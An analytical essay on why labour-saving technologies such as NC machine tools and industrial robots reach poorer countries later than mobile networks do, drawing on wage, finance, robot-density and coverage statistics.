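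The argument is hard to test mainly because poor countries tend to have both cheap labour and a high deployment wedge. ChatGDP lists high interest rates, unreliable electricity and a shortage of skilled managers among the obstacles to automation there. If capital accounts for half of a machine's yearly cost in the frontier country, and a dollar of capital costs twice as much in the poorer one, that alone produces a wedge of 1.5. A fivefold wedge with equal unit labour costs would produce the same 31-year lag as a fivefold gap in labour costs with equal wedges. A long lag for robots in a poor country is therefore not enough to show that low wages caused it.

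### Predictions to check

The main prediction is that, at the same level of income, labour-replacing technologies should lag more than equipment that replaces no labour, such as a mobile phone network. In the worked example, with a wedge of 1.5 and machine costs falling by 5% a year, a machine that only saves wages arrives 39 years late. Equipment that faces the same wedge but replaces no workers, and is worth the same to buyers in both countries, arrives only 8 years late.

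The real difference should be smaller, because people with low incomes can also pay less for a phone call. Phones and robots differ in other ways too, including how much one unit costs and how much skill it takes to use. Several comparisons can help separate the effect of wages from that of the wedge:

| Comparison | If cheap labour causes the delay | If expensive finance, power or skills cause it |
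|---|---|---|
| Labour-replacing machines and other equipment, in countries with the same income | Labour-replacing machines lag more | Equipment with similar needs lags about equally |
| Countries with similar unit labour costs but different interest rates | Lags are similar | Lags are longer where borrowing costs more |
| One country before and after its unit labour cost rises | Purchases speed up | Purchases change little |

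The speed at which machine costs fall is no help here, because a faster fall shortens the lag in both cases.

If low wages delay machines that save labour, numerically controlled machine tools should reach poor countries with less delay than robots that only take over manual work, because firms buy the tools partly for precision. Within a poor country, labour-replacing machines should be concentrated in export factories and in jobs where labour is expensive relative to what it produces.

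## Numerically controlled machine tools

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine spins the cutter and moves the metal past it, which suits flat surfaces, slots and irregular shapes. On a conventional machine, a machinist works from a drawing, sets the speed and turns handwheels to guide the cut. On a numerically controlled (NC) machine, motors guide the cut by following coded instructions, which were originally stored on punched tape. To make a different part, the operator changes the tape.

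Before numerical control (NC), firms could automate metal cutting only for long runs of identical parts, such as engine blocks. Most engineering firms produce in small or medium batches. *Machine Tool Issue Paper* gives an estimate from Jacobsson (1988) that such batches made up 70–90% of the value of Japanese output. NC therefore brought automation to the larger part of the industry.

### From punched tape to microcomputers

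The American aircraft subcontractor Parsons Corporation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing a numerically controlled (NC) machine in 1949 with money from the US Air Force. They had one by 1952, according to Alcorta's *The impact of industrial automation on industrial organization* (1995). For the next two decades NC machines were expensive and unreliable. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects to develop control systems in the mid-1950s, all of which the firms abandoned because the expected market did not appear.

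Running a machine tool involves about nine tasks, from fetching the metal to watching for broken tools. Jacobsson notes that early NC automated only two of them, setting the machine and moving the tool. In 1975 manufacturers began to build control units around microcomputers, an arrangement called computer numerical control (CNC). Microcomputers made the units cheaper, more reliable and easier to program. By the late 1980s CNC machines normally changed their own tools, and many had devices that loaded and unloaded the metal. Most statistics count NC and CNC machines together.

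The new machines mainly saved skilled work. Jacobsson calculated that they could reduce the skills needed from operators, setters and programmers by as much as 82% for the same output. The machines also created new skilled jobs. UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, expected demand for programmers, electronics maintenance staff, systems analysts and service technicians. Programmers still had to understand cutting speeds and tool wear, so some of the machinist's knowledge moved from the workshop to the office.

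### Early arrival and slow spread in rich countries

Among the firms in an international survey from the late 1960s, a British firm was the first to use numerically controlled (NC) machine tools, in 1955. France followed in 1957, Sweden in 1958, Italy in 1960, West Germany in 1962 and Austria in 1963. Use then grew slowly. In 1980, NC machines made up 3.0% of all installed machine tools in Sweden, 2.2% in West Germany and 1.6% in France, according to Ray's *The Diffusion of Mature Technologies* (1983). The share was lower in France than in West Germany, even though France had started five years earlier.

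These percentages understate the importance of NC, because one NC machine can do the work of several conventional ones. NC machines made up 6% of the machine tools produced in the United States in the mid-1980s but 45% of their value, according to *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987). Shares by number therefore can't be compared with shares by value.

Usage lags between rich countries were short. Ray puts the NC share of installed machines at 1.9% in the United States in 1976–78 and, on a similar definition, 3.3% in Britain in 1982. *Saturation Level of NC Machine-Tool Diffusion* (Tani, 1988) reports that the American share had reached 4.7% by 1983. If it rose steadily, it passed 3.3% in about 1980, so Britain was about two years behind. Japan's share rose from 0.7% in 1973 to 2.9% in 1981 and 9.2% in 1987, and matched the American share in about 1983. This date is approximate because the Japanese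 surveys left out small plants.

The NC share of installed machines changes much more slowly than the NC share of purchases. Tani shows that if factories buy the same number of machines every year and keep each for m years, the NC share of installed machines is the average NC share of purchases over the past m years. Between 1979 and 1983, 17.3% of the machine tools that American factories installed were NC, nearly four times the NC share of all installed machine tools.

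Ignoring this delay led to a poor forecast. Tchijov fitted an S-curve to the American stock up to 1983 and estimated that NC would level off at 5.8% of installed machines. Japan had passed that level by 1987. Tani instead fitted a curve to the NC share of new Japanese metal-cutting machines and estimated a ceiling of 34%.

Japan also became the main producer. In the mid-1970s, when most suppliers were making high-performance machines for large firms, some Japanese companies designed smaller, simpler CNC lathes for small and medium-sized firms. Japan's output of CNC lathes rose from 1,359 in 1975 to 19,804 in 1985, and its share of the combined output of Japan and the leading Western countries rose from 30% to almost three quarters. Jacobsson estimated that a factory making 2,000 lathes a year could produce each one for about 40% less than a factory making 100. In the United States, an NC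 lathe cost about ten times as much as a conventional one in the early 1970s and four times as much in 1985, according to Tchijov.

CNC spread to grinding machines, which finish metal surfaces with an abrasive wheel, about ten years later than to lathes in the same countries. CNC models made up 36% of the value of lathe production in 1977 but did not reach that share for grinding machines until 1987. Jacobsson attributes much of this delay to control-unit suppliers, who had only recently brought out a unit suitable for grinding. Low wages cannot explain the delay, because national wage levels were the same for both types of machine.

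### The newly industrialising countries

The best comparison with poorer countries comes from figures that Jacobsson compiled with Charles Edquist. They cover several newly industrialising countries, then a term for countries with fast-growing manufacturing. The machine counts are from 1983–85 and the worker counts from 1979 or 1980.

| Country | NC machines per 10,000 engineering workers | NC share of spending on machine tools |
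|---|---|---|
| Japan | 224 | 54% (1984) |
| Sweden | 222 | 59% (1984) |
| United States | 117 | 40% (1984) |
| West Germany | 114 | no figure |
| Britain | 105 | 62% (1984) |
| South Korea | 52 | 23% (1984) |
| Singapore | 45 | no figure |
| Yugoslavia | 17 | no figure |
| Brazil | 10 | 11% (1982) |
| India | 8 | 13% (1984) |
| Taiwan | no figure | 14% (1986) |

South Korea had 44% as many NC machines per engineering worker as the United States, Brazil 9% and India 7%. Japan's figure is less certain. Jacobsson counts about 118,000 machines there in 1984, while the survey Tani uses found 70,000 in 1987, partly because it excluded plants with 50 or fewer employees.

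The usage lags for Brazil and India were at least 16 years. The trade magazine *American Machinist* put the number of NC machines in the United States at about 12,500 in 1967. Dividing that by the 8.8 million engineering workers implied by the table gives 14 machines per 10,000 workers, more than Brazil or India had in 1983–85. The actual ratio in 1967 was probably higher, because the American workforce was smaller then.

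Lags are shorter when measured by NC's share of spending on machine tools. Alcorta reports NC shares of 52.5% for South Korea in 1992 and 26.4% for India in 1993. He calls them shares of the machine tools "used", but they must be shares of purchases, because his figure for Japan is over 70% and only 9% of Japan's installed machines were NC in 1987. If South Korea's share rose steadily from 1984, it reached the 1984 American level in about 1989, a lag of five years. South Korea was a little over eight years behind Japan. According to European Commission figures, NC machines made up 27% of American purchases in 1980, so India was about 13 years behind the United States in 1993.

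Alcorta's figures for South Korea and India do not support his conclusion that the technological gap between developed and developing countries was widening. India's share of spending doubled in nine years, while the average for developed countries was 61% in 1991, close to what Sweden and Britain had already reached in 1984. The conclusion is more plausible for other developing countries, because their imports of machine tools of all kinds fell during the 1980s.

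There is too little data to calculate a lag for most low-income countries. Jacobsson had no figures for developing countries outside the newly industrialising group and assumed that they were behind too. The World Bank classed India as low-income at the time, but India was also the world's twentieth-largest producer of machine tools, so it cannot represent countries with little engineering industry. According to Alcorta's figures, Africa bought US$45 million of machine tools in 1993, including conventional ones, or less than 1% of purchases by developing countries.

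These comparisons are more than 30 years old, so they do not show how far India has caught up since. They also give no NC share for China, which bought about 12% of the world's machine tools in 1993.

### Explanations for the delay

Jacobsson analysed how batch size affects the choice of machine, which adds a condition to the break-even argument. A CNC lathe costs more to prepare for a new part, because someone has to write a program, but makes each part faster. Suppose preparation costs US$10 on a manual lathe and US$50 on a CNC lathe. Each part costs US$4 in labour and US$0.50 in machine time on the manual lathe, and US$1 in labour and US$1.50 in machine time on the CNC lathe. The table shows how the smallest batch worth making on the CNC lathe changes with wages and the price of the machine, if preparation costs stay the same.

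| Case | Manual lathe, cost per part | CNC lathe, cost per part | CNC is cheaper for batches above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | US$4.50 | US$2.50 | 20 parts |
| Operators earn half as much | US$2.50 | US$2.00 | 80 parts |
| CNC lathe costs twice as much | US$4.50 | US$4.00 | 80 parts |
| Both | US$2.50 | US$3.50 | never |

In this example, the CNC lathe is still worth buying for larger batches after either change alone, but not after both. The decision also depends on batch size and on how often a firm repeats a batch, since it can reuse the program at almost no cost. Some economists at the time argued that the products made in newly industrialising countries offered less scope for NC, and Jacobsson thought this might be partly true.

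High machine prices were an obstacle in Brazil, which from the early 1980s reserved its control-unit market for local firms. Erber (1990), in *Co-operation in Industrial Automation Between Argentina and Brazil*, cites executives of an Argentine machine-tool maker who said that Brazilian units cost about four times as much as Japanese ones. An unpublished Brazilian government study found a smaller gap, with Brazilian units costing 1.9 times as much as their foreign equivalents in 1983 and 1.6 times as much in 1987. By 1987, units designed by Brazilian firms cost the same as foreign ones, while those made under foreign licence cost 2.7 times as much. Output of control units still grew about fivefold between 1984 and 1987, so the high prices did not stop NC from spreading.

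Argentina had cut its protection against imports drastically in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s it had about 500 NC machines and Brazil had about 1,700, but Brazil's industrial output was almost five times as large. Argentina therefore had nearly 50% more machines than Brazil relative to output. This fits the view that protection slowed the spread of NC machines in Brazil, but the comparison is imperfect because Jacobsson lists Argentina among the countries whose policies also favoured local machine-tool makers.

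Countries that made many NC machines did not necessarily use them widely. Taiwan made 1,917 in 1986, more than any other newly industrialising country, but it specialised in simpler models and sold them mainly to developed countries, especially in North America. NC machines made up only 14% of Taiwan's spending on machine tools that year, even though it had not greatly restricted imports. The share was about the same in India, which made a tenth as many NC machines, and much higher in South Korea, which also made fewer than Taiwan.

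A shortage of skills could have either sped up or slowed the spread of NC machine tools to newly industrialising countries. In *Electronics and the Technology Gap*, Jacobsson (1982) argued that NC would probably shift comparative advantage towards these countries, because it mainly saved skilled labour, which rich countries had more of. By 1988 the same countries were far behind in using NC, and Jacobsson pointed to a lack of information and of people who could use, repair and maintain the machines, especially in smaller firms. The two observations are compatible, because a workshop that needs fewer machinists may still be unable to run an NC machine if nobody nearby can repair its electronics.

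Precision was probably a weaker reason to buy numerically controlled (NC) tools than its supporters claimed. Jacobsson accepts that a few products, such as some military ones, needed accuracy that only NC could achieve, but suspects that firms often gave this reason because their machinists lacked skill. Newly industrialising countries also had few demanding export customers, because they made most of the relevant products for protected home markets. This weakens the prediction that precision would bring NC to poorer countries early.

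The gains from NC were also small for the firm as a whole. In a West German study, NC reduced the cost of making a part by 3% to 40%. Jacobsson estimates that machining accounts for about 15% of a typical engineering firm's costs, so even a 40% saving on all machining would lower total costs by only 6%. A firm that kept its manual lathes could remain competitive for years.

Jacobsson thought that NC was spreading more slowly in newly industrialising countries than was best for them, but that low wages would probably keep its use below rich-country levels even without the other obstacles. But wages alone don't explain the differences between countries well. American wages were higher than British or Japanese wages in 1984, yet NC made up a smaller share of spending in the United States. Brazil's income per person was several times India's and not far below South Korea's, but Brazil had only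 slightly more NC machines per engineering worker than India and a fifth as many as South Korea.

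## Industrial robots

Industrial robots hold and move things, whereas CNC machine tools cut metal. A robot might carry parts between machines, guide a welding torch or fit components together. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) is an industry association in Frankfurt that compiles the world's robot statistics. Its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives the standard definition, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This is usually a mechanical arm that moves in at least three independent ways and that its owner can reprogram for a different job. An automatic loom does not count, because it does only one job.

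Robots mostly take over manual work, so if low wages delay the adoption of machines, the delay should be easier to see in robots than in machine tools. Besides saving labour, firms buy robots to improve quality and to relieve people of dangerous and laborious tasks, according to *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2005).

### What a buyer pays for

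The robot itself makes up about a third of the cost of a working system, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000). The buyer also needs a gripper or welding gun, conveyors that bring each part to the right position, and fences or sensors that protect people nearby. Engineers then have to assemble and program the system. In 1998 factories worldwide bought 71,000 robots for US$4.2 billion, or about US$59,000 each, which implies nearly US$180,000 for a complete system. Two decades later, *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, assumed US$250,000.

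If the robot is a third of a system's cost, halving its price makes the system only a sixth cheaper. Much of the rest pays for on-site engineering, so a shortage of engineers raises the deployment wedge even where robots cost the same as elsewhere. Robot prices fell sharply in the 1990s, but UNECE reports that they stopped falling after 2000. Buyers still got better robots for their money each year, but the improvement was slower than before.

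### Spread since 1961

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in New Jersey in 1961, but the UN's cumulative sales figures start only at the end of the 1960s. Japan dominated the first boom, buying about 60,000 of the roughly 81,000 robots sold worldwide in 1990, though its count included simpler machines that other countries left out.

At the end of 2004, Japan still had 42% of the world's working robots, while China had 7,096, less than 1%. Twenty years later, China had 43.5% and Japan had 9.7% (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). The world total reached 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and China installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 new robots that year.

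Tiny numbers of robots had reached many poorer countries long before this. A UNECE table lists 250 in India, 47 in Indonesia and 28 in the Philippines at the end of 2003. It does not show when the first robots arrived, so these countries' adoption lags were at most 42 years and probably shorter.

### Two sets of densities for the same year

Robot density is the number of working industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. IFR has published two sets of densities for 2024 that are not comparable. Müller gives 177 for the world and 567 for China, which ranked third. In April 2026, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave 132 for the world and 166 for China, which ranked 22nd.

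Both density figures for China are based on about 2 million robots, but the number of workers changed because IFR switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Dividing the number of robots by each density gives about 36 million manufacturing workers in China under the old figure and about 122 million under the new one. The same calculation for the world gives an increase of about 90 million workers, so the Chinese revision explains nearly all of the fall in the world average. The densities of South Korea, Singapore, Germany and Japan stayed the same.

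The old figures are still in circulation, and comparing them with new ones can create a false trend. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reported a world density of 162 for 2023, while the newest figure is 152 for 2025. This looks like a decline, but the number of robots grew by about 9% a year over that period.

The 2025 densities come from *World Robotics 2026*. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish trade press report, says that the Chinese figure now uses employment data from the National Economic Census. From 2024 to 2025, the world average rose by 15%, but Asia's rose by only 10%, North America's by 5% and the European Union's by 4%. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots that year. Further revisions seem a more likely cause than real changes of that size,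 so even comparing 2024 with 2025 requires care.

The table compares the 2025 densities with those that UNECE published for 2004 and ITIF published for 2017. It leaves out China's 2017 figure, which predates the revision.

| Country | 2004 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 144 | 710 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | no figure | 658 | 873 |
| Germany | 162 | 322 | 469 |
| Japan | 329 | 308 | 452 |
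| United States | 69 | 200 | 323 |
| China | no figure | no revised figure | 193 |
| Mexico | no figure | no figure | 64 |
| India | no figure | 3 | no figure |

The 2004 figures for Japan and South Korea are too high to compare with the others, because both countries counted all types of robot.

### How many years behind

Mexico had fewer robots per worker in 2025 than the United States had in 2004. North America's robot stock grew by about 8% in 2004, so the United States probably passed Mexico's 2025 level in about 2003. That gives Mexico a usage lag of about 22 years. The lag is likely to grow, because robot installations in Mexico have been falling for three years.

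China is catching up fast. Its density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, to 193 robots per 10,000 workers, which implies about 78 in 2020. If American density rose steadily from 2004 to 2017, it passed 78 in about 2005 and 193 in about 2016. China's lag behind the United States therefore shrank from about 15 years in 2020 to about 9 in 2025. Its lag behind Germany, measured the same way, was 18 or 19 years in 2025. Japan had passed China's 2025 level before 2004, even if it counted its robots generously.

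Rich countries also trail one another by many years. The United States reached Germany's 2017 robot density only in 2025, which put it about eight years behind, almost as far as China was behind the United States. Wage differences do not explain South Korea's lead over the United States and Germany. ITIF puts average yearly manufacturing pay, including benefits, at US$45,960 in South Korea, and its *Robots and International Economic Development* puts it at US$72,000 in the United States. Yet South Korea had three and a half times as many robots per worker as the United States in 2017.

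### Robots relative to wages

ITIF tried to calculate how many robots each of 27 countries "should" have, given what its factory workers earn. It took a US$250,000 system running two shifts a day and estimated how many months of saved wages would pay for it. It then compared each country's density with the world average and its payback time with the average for the 27 countries. In symbols:

actual density / expected density = (D / 85) × (P / A)

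D is the country's robot density, 85 was the world average in 2017, P is the country's payback time and A is the average payback time. South Korea had 710 robots per 10,000 workers, or 8.35 times the world average, and a payback time of 15 months, or 0.41 of the average. Multiplying the two gives 3.4, so South Korea had 3.4 times as many robots as expected. (ITIF describes this step as a division by the payback ratio, but only multiplication reproduces its results.)

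The table shows ITIF's ratios for several countries and the expected densities calculated from them. Thailand's density of 48 comes from MIT Technology Review.

| Country | Density in 2017 | Expected density | Actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 710 | 207 | 3.4 |
| Thailand | 48 | 19 | 2.6 |
| Germany | 322 | 393 | 0.82 |
| United States | 200 | 392 | 0.51 |
| India | 3 | 9 | 0.34 |

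In 2017, China's ratio was 2.5, Mexico's 1.2 and Brazil's 0.17. ITIF's 2021 edition gives the same 2017 figures because it reprints a 2019 article.

The ranking cannot show that low wages reduce robot use, because ITIF's formula already assumes they do. ITIF assumes that a country where a robot takes twice as long to pay for itself should have half as many robots per worker, rather than estimating from data how density varies with pay. If the true relationship is weaker, poor countries' expected densities are too low and their ratios of actual to expected density are too high. Thailand ranks far above Germany, although it has a seventh as many robots per worker.

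ITIF also doesn't adjust pay for output per worker or account for interest rates or the mix of industries, though it acknowledges that carmakers buy between 30% and 60% of robots, depending on the country. The ranking is more useful for showing how much remains unexplained. Thailand, India and Brazil all pay far less than Germany, yet their ratios differ by a factor of up to 15.

China stood out in more recent ITIF updates. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) reported that China had 18% more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States in 2021, before adjusting for wages. According to ITIF (2024), China had 12.5 times more robots than expected in 2022, while the United States had 70% of its expected number.

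Both updates predate the revision of China's employment data. On the revised figures, China's robot density was just over half of America's in 2024 and 60% of it in 2025. If the revision changes the 2022 figures in the same proportion as those for 2024, and ITIF's method has stayed the same, China's ratio falls from about 13 to about 5. The American ratio rises from 70% to about 94%, because the revision lowers the world average that ITIF uses for comparison. The same correction would reduce China's 2017 ratio from 2.5 to about 1, meaning that its density matched what its wages predicted. The correction for 2017 may differ, but undercounted workers could explain most of China's early lead over the density its wages predicted.

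### China and India

China and India have similar populations, but China installs far more robots, and the gap has widened. China installed nine times as many robots as India in 2004 and 34 times as many in 2025. India installed almost 10,500 in 2025, three times as many as China did in 2004, so its yearly installations were less than 21 years behind China's. Indian installations grew by 27% a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, India would reach China's 2025 total in about 15 years, although growth usually slows as a market gets larger.

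Wages explain part of the difference. Chinese manufacturing wages rose by more than 50% between 2010 and 2014, according to Fortune (2017). Stanford SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a summary of research by Hong Cheng and colleagues, attributes the growth of automation to rising wages, a labour shortage and the wish to keep the whole industrial value chain in China. This fits the prediction that purchases speed up when a country's labour becomes more expensive. The fit is weaker if output per worker also rose and kept unit labour costs down.

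In ITIF's original figures for 2017, China's ratio of actual robots to the number expected from wages was about seven times India's, so wages did not explain most of the difference between the two countries. The 2024 correction to Chinese employment reduces that multiple to about two. The comparison is only as reliable as ITIF's assumption about payback times, but it suggests that there was less for Chinese policy to explain in 2017 than ITIF believed.

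China also has large industries that suit robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's electrical and electronics factories installed 96,400 robots in 2025, its car industry 78,900 and its metal and machinery firms 78,700. Each of these industries installed more than seven times as many robots as all of India. India is one of the world's largest car producers, so a lack of car factories cannot be the main reason it installs so few. How its factories build cars, and how much electronics it makes, probably matter more.

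The size of China's subsidies is hard to establish. Guangdong province announced 943 billion yuan (about US$135 billion) to help firms replace workers with machines, and Anhui announced 600 billion yuan for industrial upgrading more broadly. ITIF doubts these figures and mentions a Boston Consulting Group estimate of about US$6 billion. It still concludes that China subsidised robots more than any other country, in total and per robot.

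Subsidies and wages in China rose over the same period, so their effects on robot adoption cannot be separated using Chinese data alone. IFR's president credits the national robotics strategy of the past ten years, while the federation stresses an ageing population and labour shortages in its forecast for China. Studies of minimum wages, labour law and ageing offer a better test of how cheap labour affects robot adoption.

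China also benefits from having domestic robot makers, which supplied 195,000 robots in 2025, or 55% of Chinese installations. ITIF reports that Chinese robots are generally not as good as the best Western ones but are usually cheaper. Habakkuk's reasoning about English machines implies that cheap local robots should let Chinese firms break even earlier. Imports still matter, though, and foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27% in 2025, faster than domestic suppliers'.

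### Where a robot costs decades of wages

Low-income countries hardly appear in robot statistics. South Africa is the only African country in UNECE's table for 2004, with 430 robots compared with Germany's 120,544. IFR's 2026 announcements mention no low-income country, but they focus on the largest markets.

ITIF uses a simple calculation to explain why firms in such places would not buy robots. Suppose a US$250,000 system replaces two workers, one on each shift, and a firm wants its money back within five years. The table calculates the payback time by dividing the system's cost by the two workers' pay. It also estimates when that time would fall to five years, using a Boston Consulting Group forecast cited by ITIF. In that forecast, robots become 20% cheaper and perform 5% better over a decade, so the cost of a given amount of robot work falls by about 2.7% a year. The dates count from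 2019, when ITIF's article first appeared.

| Country | Yearly pay | Payback | Five-year payback if pay is constant | Five-year payback if pay rises 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$72,000 | 1.7 years | already reached | already reached |
| Mexico | US$14,000 | 8.9 years | about 2040 | about 2028 |
| Philippines | US$4,200 | 30 years | about 2085 | about 2046 |

ITIF's own payback times are slightly different. Its figure for the United States, less than a year, fits four replaced workers better than two.

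The dates in the last two columns are nearly four decades apart for the Philippines, so wage growth matters more there than the forecast fall in robot costs. If the price of a system suddenly fell to US$50,000, it would pay for itself in 1.8 years in Mexico and about six in the Philippines. ITIF considered such a price unlikely, but cheap Chinese robots could lower costs in poorer countries faster than the forecast assumes.

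The calculation also has errors in both directions. It assumes that a robot replaces exactly two workers everywhere. If Philippine workers produce less per shift than American ones, a robot replaces more of them and pays for itself sooner. If the factory runs only one shift, the payback takes twice as long, and interest, repairs and power cuts lengthen it further. A country with lower pay than the Philippines would have to wait even longer, unless its wages grew faster.

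However, a country's average pay does not reliably predict who will buy robots first. Mexican factories installed almost 5,200 robots in 2025 despite an average payback period of nearly nine years. In Brazil, installations rose by 38% to almost 4,300 that year, and the car industry tripled its purchases to almost 2,100. IFR thinks the most likely reason was that Chinese carmakers were building factories there. A multinational can bring its production methods and suppliers with it, so its factories may use many robots well before local firms buy any.

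## Mobile telephony

A mobile phone works only within range of a base station, which is radio equipment on a tower or roof that connects the phone to the telephone network. Somebody has to pay for the stations before anyone can make a call, so mobile telephony is a capital-embodied technology, like robots and machine tools. But it spread much further in poor countries than they did.

### How networks reached poor countries

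In the 1980s a typical poor country had one state-owned telephone company, few lines and a long waiting list. Over the next two decades most governments sold mobile licences to private firms, usually more than one, which competed on price and coverage. Some governments waited much longer. Ethiopia licensed its first private competitor in 2021, about two decades after neighbouring Kenya had two rival networks.

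A landline company has to run a wire to every customer, whereas one mobile tower serves everybody within several kilometres. Mobile operators could therefore start in the capital and add towers in smaller towns as money came in. Where grid power was unreliable or missing, they ran the towers on diesel generators, which raised their costs but let customers make calls during a power cut.

Prepaid credit let operators sell phone service to people without bank accounts or regular incomes. Customers bought small amounts of calling time from street sellers, and operators did not have to chase unpaid bills. The operators also did most of the borrowing, often with the help of foreign shareholders, whereas a workshop that wants a machine tool has to find the finance itself.

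Handsets became cheaper because most countries chose the same technical standard, GSM, so manufacturers could sell the same models almost everywhere. In 2005 a group of operators ordered basic phones from Motorola for less than US$40 each. People who could not afford a new phone bought a used one or paid to borrow somebody else's. From the late 1990s, village women in Bangladesh took out small loans to buy phones and sold calls to their neighbours. In 2024, 710 million people still used mobile internet on a device that was not their own, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, a report by the mobile operators' industry association, GSMA.

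### Subscriptions and owners

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, collects the standard statistics. Its older figures divide countries only into developed and developing. Developing countries had about 23 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2005, nearly 70 in 2010 and just over 90 in 2015. Developed countries had about 82 in 2005, about 113 in 2010 and just over 120 in 2015. Developing countries therefore reached the developed countries' 2005 level in about 2013, a usage lag of eight years.

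Subscriptions overstate the number of people with phones, because many people have several SIM cards. World Report Now's *Mobile subscriptions by country*, which republishes World Bank data, gives a world average of 111.5 subscriptions per 100 people in 2025 and lists Fiji with 574. But only 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, according to ITU (2026). The table compares high-income and low-income countries on phone ownership and three other measures.

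| Measure, 2026 | High-income | Low-income | Low-income as share of high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% | at most 60% |
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% | 34% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB | 17% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% | 5% |

The gap between high-income and low-income countries is narrowest for owning any kind of phone, and wider for anything that needs a better phone or a newer network. A forecast based on phone ownership would therefore overestimate how much people in low-income countries use the internet.

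### Phones in use and people within reach of a signal

WIPO has separate estimates for cellphones and for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. 2G was the first digital generation, and 3G and 4G made it practical to use the internet on phones. The table adds landline telephones for comparison. Use intensity is relative to advanced economies, after WIPO's adjustment for income.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Use intensity | What the data count | Usable country estimates |
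|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephones | 1876 | 51 | 28% | telephones | 49 of 139 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43% | phones in use | 71 of 73 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 110% | people within reach | 23 of 110 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 98% | people within reach | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% | people within reach | 32 of 54 |

The average lag of 14 years for cellphones is counted from a 1973 prototype. The first commercial cellular network opened in Japan in 1979, so nobody could subscribe for the first six of those years. Counted from 1979, the average lag is about eight years.

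The use intensities for cellphones are based on the number of phones, while those for networks are based on coverage, as the fifth column shows. This is why developing economies can have less than half as many phones as advanced ones, after adjusting for income, but a 4G use intensity that is a third higher, even though a person needs a phone to use any of the three networks.

Even as a measure of coverage, 135% cannot be literally true, because a country cannot cover more people than it has. In high-income countries 5G covers 86% of people, and 4G normally covers at least as many. 135% of 86% would be 116% of the population. The excess must come from the way WIPO's model adjusts the data.

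The 43% for cellphones is also uncertain, and could be too high or too low. If the 71 countries include all 17 advanced economies, the average for the other 54 is only about 33%. But the cellphone data stop in 2003, before most of the growth in poor countries. By Kenny and Yang's count, the poorest fifth of countries had 64% as many subscriptions per person as the richest fifth by 2020, even without an adjustment for income. The current intensity is therefore probably well above 43%, though it has not reached the parity that the network figures suggest.

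The short lags for 3G and 4G also partly reflect work that operators had already done for 2G. An operator that introduces a new generation can often put the equipment on its existing towers and use the same power supply and sales network. The two-year lag for 4G is thus closer to the time needed to upgrade a network than to the time needed to build one.

The trend towards faster and more equal coverage did not continue with 5G. Commercial 5G networks opened in 2019, and seven years later they reached only 4% of people in low-income countries. One likely reason is that operators gain little from providing a 5G signal where few customers have phones that can receive it. GSMA reports that 60% of mobile internet subscribers in Sub-Saharan Africa still have a 3G smartphone or a more basic phone, compared with 16% worldwide.

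### Covered but not connected

GSMA divides people who do not use mobile internet into two groups. The coverage gap is those who live outside the range of a mobile broadband network (3G or better), and the usage gap is those who live within range. It counts only people with their own device as users.

| Share of world population | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet users | 33% | 58% |
| Usage gap | 48% | 38% |
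| Coverage gap | 19% | 4% |

Over those nine years the number of people without coverage fell from 1.38 billion to 0.3 billion, while the usage gap shrank only from about 3.6 billion to 3.1 billion. The usage gap was still 3.1 billion at the end of 2025, according to GSMA (2026). About 160 million people started using mobile internet that year, 30 million fewer than the year before. At that pace it would take more than 20 years to connect the 3.4 billion people still not using it, even if the population stopped growing.

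TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that Africa's coverage gap fell from 41% of the population in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while its usage gap rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. Networks reached new people faster than those people bought phones, though the same figures imply that the share of Africans online still rose, from around 15% to 27%. By late 2026, mobile broadband covered 92% of Africans and 28% used it on their own device, so fewer than a third of those covered were users.

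Children make up part of the usage gap. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 25% of all people use mobile internet, compared with 42% of adults. A gap of zero is not a realistic benchmark, because even in North America, where most people can afford phones, the gap is 18% of the population. Sub-Saharan Africa's gap is far larger, at 65%, and children alone cannot account for the difference, since most adults in the region do not use mobile internet.

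GSMA surveyed more than 17,100 people face to face in 15 low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Among those who had heard of mobile internet, the most common reasons for not using it were cost, mainly of the handset, and a lack of reading or digital skills. These results exclude people who had never heard of it, and some countries still have many of them. A shortage of local content and services is another significant barrier in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026).

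Handsets and mobile data are expensive relative to income in poorer countries. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. ITU reports that the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, compared with a world median of 1.2%.

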